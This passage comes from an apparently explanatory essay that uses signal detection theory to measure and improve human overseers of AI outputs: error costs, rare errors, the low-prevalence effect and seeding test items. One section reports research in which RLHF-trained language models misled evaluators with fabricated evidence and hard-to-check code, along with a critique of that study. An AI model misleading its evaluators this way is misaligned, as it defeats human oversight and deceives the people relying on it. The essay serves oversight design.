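| Training | 149 | 453 | 933 | 1,733 |
| Training, plus an instruction to reject more | 339 | 455 | 639 | 945 |
| Training, with the best threshold for each cost | 47 | 428 | 621 | 749 |
| Accept everything | 50 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Reject everything | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, training is much better than the warning. But the warned overseer misses four fewer bad outputs than the trained one and raises about 200 more false alarms, so the two interventions come out equal when a miss is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the warning is better.

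Even then, the employer can do better by combining the training with a stricter instruction. If the trained overseer rejected 35% of good outputs, as the warned one does, she would miss about six bad outputs, compared with 16 at her usual threshold and 12 for the warned overseer. At 100 to 1, her mistakes would cost 945, far less than with the warning or the training alone. At equal costs, however, the same instruction would raise the total from 149 to 339.

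The last two rows show whether oversight is worth having. At equal costs, accepting everything costs 50, which is less than using the baseline overseer, the warned one, or the trained one at her usual threshold. β is 19 in this case, so an untrained overseer's best criterion is 2.69, at which she would reject fewer than 2% of bad outputs. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, rejecting everything costs less than using the warned overseer or the trained one at her usual threshold.

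### When bad outputs are rare

The warning raises the hit rate by 16 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 15. It is better than doing nothing only if a miss is more than [P(good) ÷ P(bad)] × (0.15 ÷ 0.16) times as harmful as a false alarm. That threshold is about 18 when 5% of outputs are bad, 93 when 1% are, and 937 when 0.1% are.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) made a similar argument about false news in *Research note*. They simulated a score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. Because false news is rare, making people less likely to believe it improved the score much less than raising their trust in reliable sources did. The Daily Guardian's *Are we fighting misinformation the wrong way?* reports that a 2026 review by Altay put the share of unreliable news in Europe and the United States at 0.7% to 6%.

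The same arithmetic applies to oversight. If 1% of 1,000 outputs are bad, lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point saves about ten good outputs from being wrongly rejected, while raising the hit rate by one point catches 0.1 more bad outputs on average. An employer should therefore work on false alarms first, unless a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. That exception matters because one bad medical dose or security flaw may do more harm than hundreds of needless checks.

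Frequent false alarms may also make people ignore an overseer's objections. The closest evidence comes from automated alarms. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, describe "alarm fatigue" in intensive care units, where many alarms require no response from staff. If colleagues overrode a random 21% of the warned overseer's rejections, she would stop no more errors than before the warning but would still block about 28% of good outputs, up from 20%. The cost table leaves out this effect, so it makes the warning look better than it is.

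### Why overseers behave differently at work

Overseers see far fewer errors at work than in a balanced test, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Psychologists have studied this mainly in visual search, where an observer looks for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Reporting a target is a hit if it is there and a false alarm if it is not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

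Most of this effect is a criterion shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers' criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations stricter (interval 1.46 to 2.14) when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not differ significantly. Smaller studies found larger shifts, possibly because of publication bias, so the true average could be smaller.

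Professionals are affected too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer.

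| | At work | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The values of d′ and c were calculated from the published rates. If the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the 0.44 difference in the criterion is about 0.15 to 0.73, and the interval for the difference in sensitivity includes zero. The radiologists also knew that no patient's care depended on the laboratory session, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues think it unlikely that this knowledge contributed, because lower motivation in the laboratory should have led to more misses there, not fewer.

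Some of this shift is appropriate, since the formula gives a higher criterion when bad outputs are rare. But it also means the hit rate will be lower at work than in the trial. If the trained overseer's criterion rose by 0.44 at work, she would catch 51% of bad outputs instead of 68%, and reject 6% of good ones instead of 14%. This would be an improvement if missing a bad output and rejecting a good one were equally costly, but if a miss were 100 times as costly, the total cost would rise from 1,733 to about 2,500.

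The size and even the direction of the shift may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when observers learned after each trial whether they were right, probably because the feedback reminded them how rare targets were. They also describe classification tasks without feedback in which people instead counted more borderline items as members of a category as it became rarer. Overseers of AI often get little feedback, and they both search for faults and classify what they find, so an employer cannot assume that they will drift towards acceptance.

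Adding reviewers does not reliably fix the problem if rarity affects them all in the same way. In one condition of an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues re-analysed, 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the average participant missed 51% of those. Majority votes of seven people missed even more, because majority voting tends to amplify whichever answer most people favour.

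Time on the task also matters. Factory inspectors report fewer faults late in a shift, and classic research on vigilance, meaning sustained attention to rare events, found that people detect fewer rare signals as time passes. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. AI outputs usually stay on the screen too, so overseers are less likely to miss an error through a momentary lapse.

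A warning's effect will probably fade, because people would come to expect fewer errors after weeks of mostly good outputs. The effect of training people to recognize particular faults should last longer if the AI system keeps making the same kinds of mistakes.

### When the outputs change

Sensitivity depends on both the overseer and the outputs, so it can fall even if the overseer stays the same. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how this might happen when developers train a model to win human approval. They tested people on a model's outputs from before and after such training, using two setups with questions about long passages and one with programming problems. The 35 evaluators in the question-answering setups had three minutes per answer. The ten students who checked programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

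Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of the wrong outputs. Acceptance of wrong outputs rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering setup, from 47% to 70% in the other, and from 30% to 48% in programming. These rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems do not explain the increase.

People also tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They did not know which version they were judging, and in the question-answering setups they used the full three minutes for both. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. But the trained model's wrong answers came with more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions, and its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

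In signal detection terms, the hump for wrong outputs moved towards the hump for right ones. If right answers looked the same and people kept the same cutoff, the rise from 41% to 65% corresponds to a move of 0.62 standard deviations. The same move would lower the trained overseer's d′ from 1.55 to 0.93, below the untrained baseline of 1.09. She would catch 44% of bad outputs instead of 68%, with no change in false alarms. Her c would rise from 0.31 to 0.61 even with the same cutoff, because c is measured from the midpoint between the humps, and that midpoint would move.

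People may also have accepted more wrong answers because the trained model made everything look more convincing, which would be a criterion shift. But the overall error rates suggest that sensitivity fell too. In the setup where acceptance rose to 65%, people's error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%. If the model was right about half the time, as it was in the other question-answering setup, people did worse than guessing. With an even mix of right and wrong answers, anyone with a positive d′ does better than guessing at every criterion.

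Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering setups cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that scored the answers during training never saw the passage, so training could reward answers only for being persuasive, not for being correct.

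When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages and used a newer model in one of the setups, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with people, so it is unknown whether the remaining wrong answers had become harder to spot. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly overstates the effect. Wen and colleagues' results still show that the same kind of evaluator can do much worse on one model's errors than on another's, so an employer who replaces a model cannot assume that an old test of her overseers still applies.

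A better model also lowers the base rate of wrong outputs. If it falls from 5% to 1%, β rises about fivefold, and the best criterion for the trained overseer rises by 1.07. An overseer who keeps her old threshold will then reject too many good outputs.

### A monitoring routine

The way to track overseers at work is to mix outputs of known quality into their normal queue. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of travellers' bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners learn at once when they have spotted a planted image, and those whose monthly results are too low must take further training.

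In *Human review*, the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, also advises organizations to log reviewers' decisions. It suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree with the AI. Planted errors measure only the hit rate, so the test must also include good outputs, preferably ones that are not obviously right.

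Ordinary work can be used to check the false-alarm rate. Suppose a trained overseer catches 68% of seeded errors and rejects 16.7% of ordinary outputs, and an expert audit of a random sample finds that 5% of ordinary outputs are bad. If real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones, 3.4 of the 16.7 percentage points are correct rejections. The other 13.3 points are false alarms, so the overseer wrongly rejects 14% of the good outputs. The audit also supplies the base rate for the threshold formula. If the audit covers 400 outputs, the 95% interval around 5% runs from about 3% to 7%.

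Seeding must not make errors noticeably more common. If an overseer judges 4,000 ordinary outputs in a quarter, 200 of them bad, adding 100 bad and 100 good ones raises the share of bad outputs from 5% to only about 7%. If the overseer accepts a seeded error, the software must stop it from reaching a customer. Evans and colleagues invented patient details for the mammograms they inserted, and revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to report it as abnormal. No radiologist reported noticing an inserted case.

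If overseers receive feedback on seeded items, the mix of those items can shift their criterion. Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the unlabelled images but varied it in the images that came with feedback. Increasing the share in the feedback images from 20% to 50% led people to miss fewer cancerous cells and raise more false alarms. An employer can use this effect to adjust how readily overseers reject items, but should keep the mix constant when comparing results over time.

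Seeding may also help people find errors, but mainly errors like the seeded ones. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 81 people searched for two rare letters among other letters. Adding trials that usually contained one of the two raised the hit rate for that letter from 70.5% to 78.9%. The increase for the other letter was not significant. False alarms stayed below 2%, which they take as a sign of better sensitivity. That evidence is weak, because a lower threshold for reporting a letter could have produced the same gain while raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to only about 2%.

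Other attempts have worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Measurement is therefore a better reason to seed test cases than any direct benefit.

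With 100 seeded items of each kind, the trained overseer's d′ has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.4. For ten such overseers together, the margin on those items is about ±0.13, if their judgments are independent and they differ little in ability. That is precise enough to notice a drop in the team's performance within a quarter, though judging one person's performance takes longer.

Before a new model goes into use, overseers should take a fresh test on its real outputs, including its real errors. Old seeded errors would show only whether people can still spot the previous model's mistakes. The employer should then recalculate the threshold from the new base rate and d′, and replace the seeded items. A major change to the model's instructions or tasks calls for the same test. Between tests, the two rates together suggest what has gone wrong:

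| Hits | False alarms | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| fall | fall | overseers have become readier to accept | check the costs and base rate, then adjust the instruction or the mix of seeded items |
| rise | rise | overseers have become readier to reject | make the same checks, and give feedback on good outputs they rejected |
| fall | steady or rise | errors are harder to spot, or overseers check less carefully | compare old and new errors, then retrain or allow more time |
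| steady | rise | good outputs look more doubtful, or overseers rely on a poor cue | ask for reasons for rejections and check them against good outputs |
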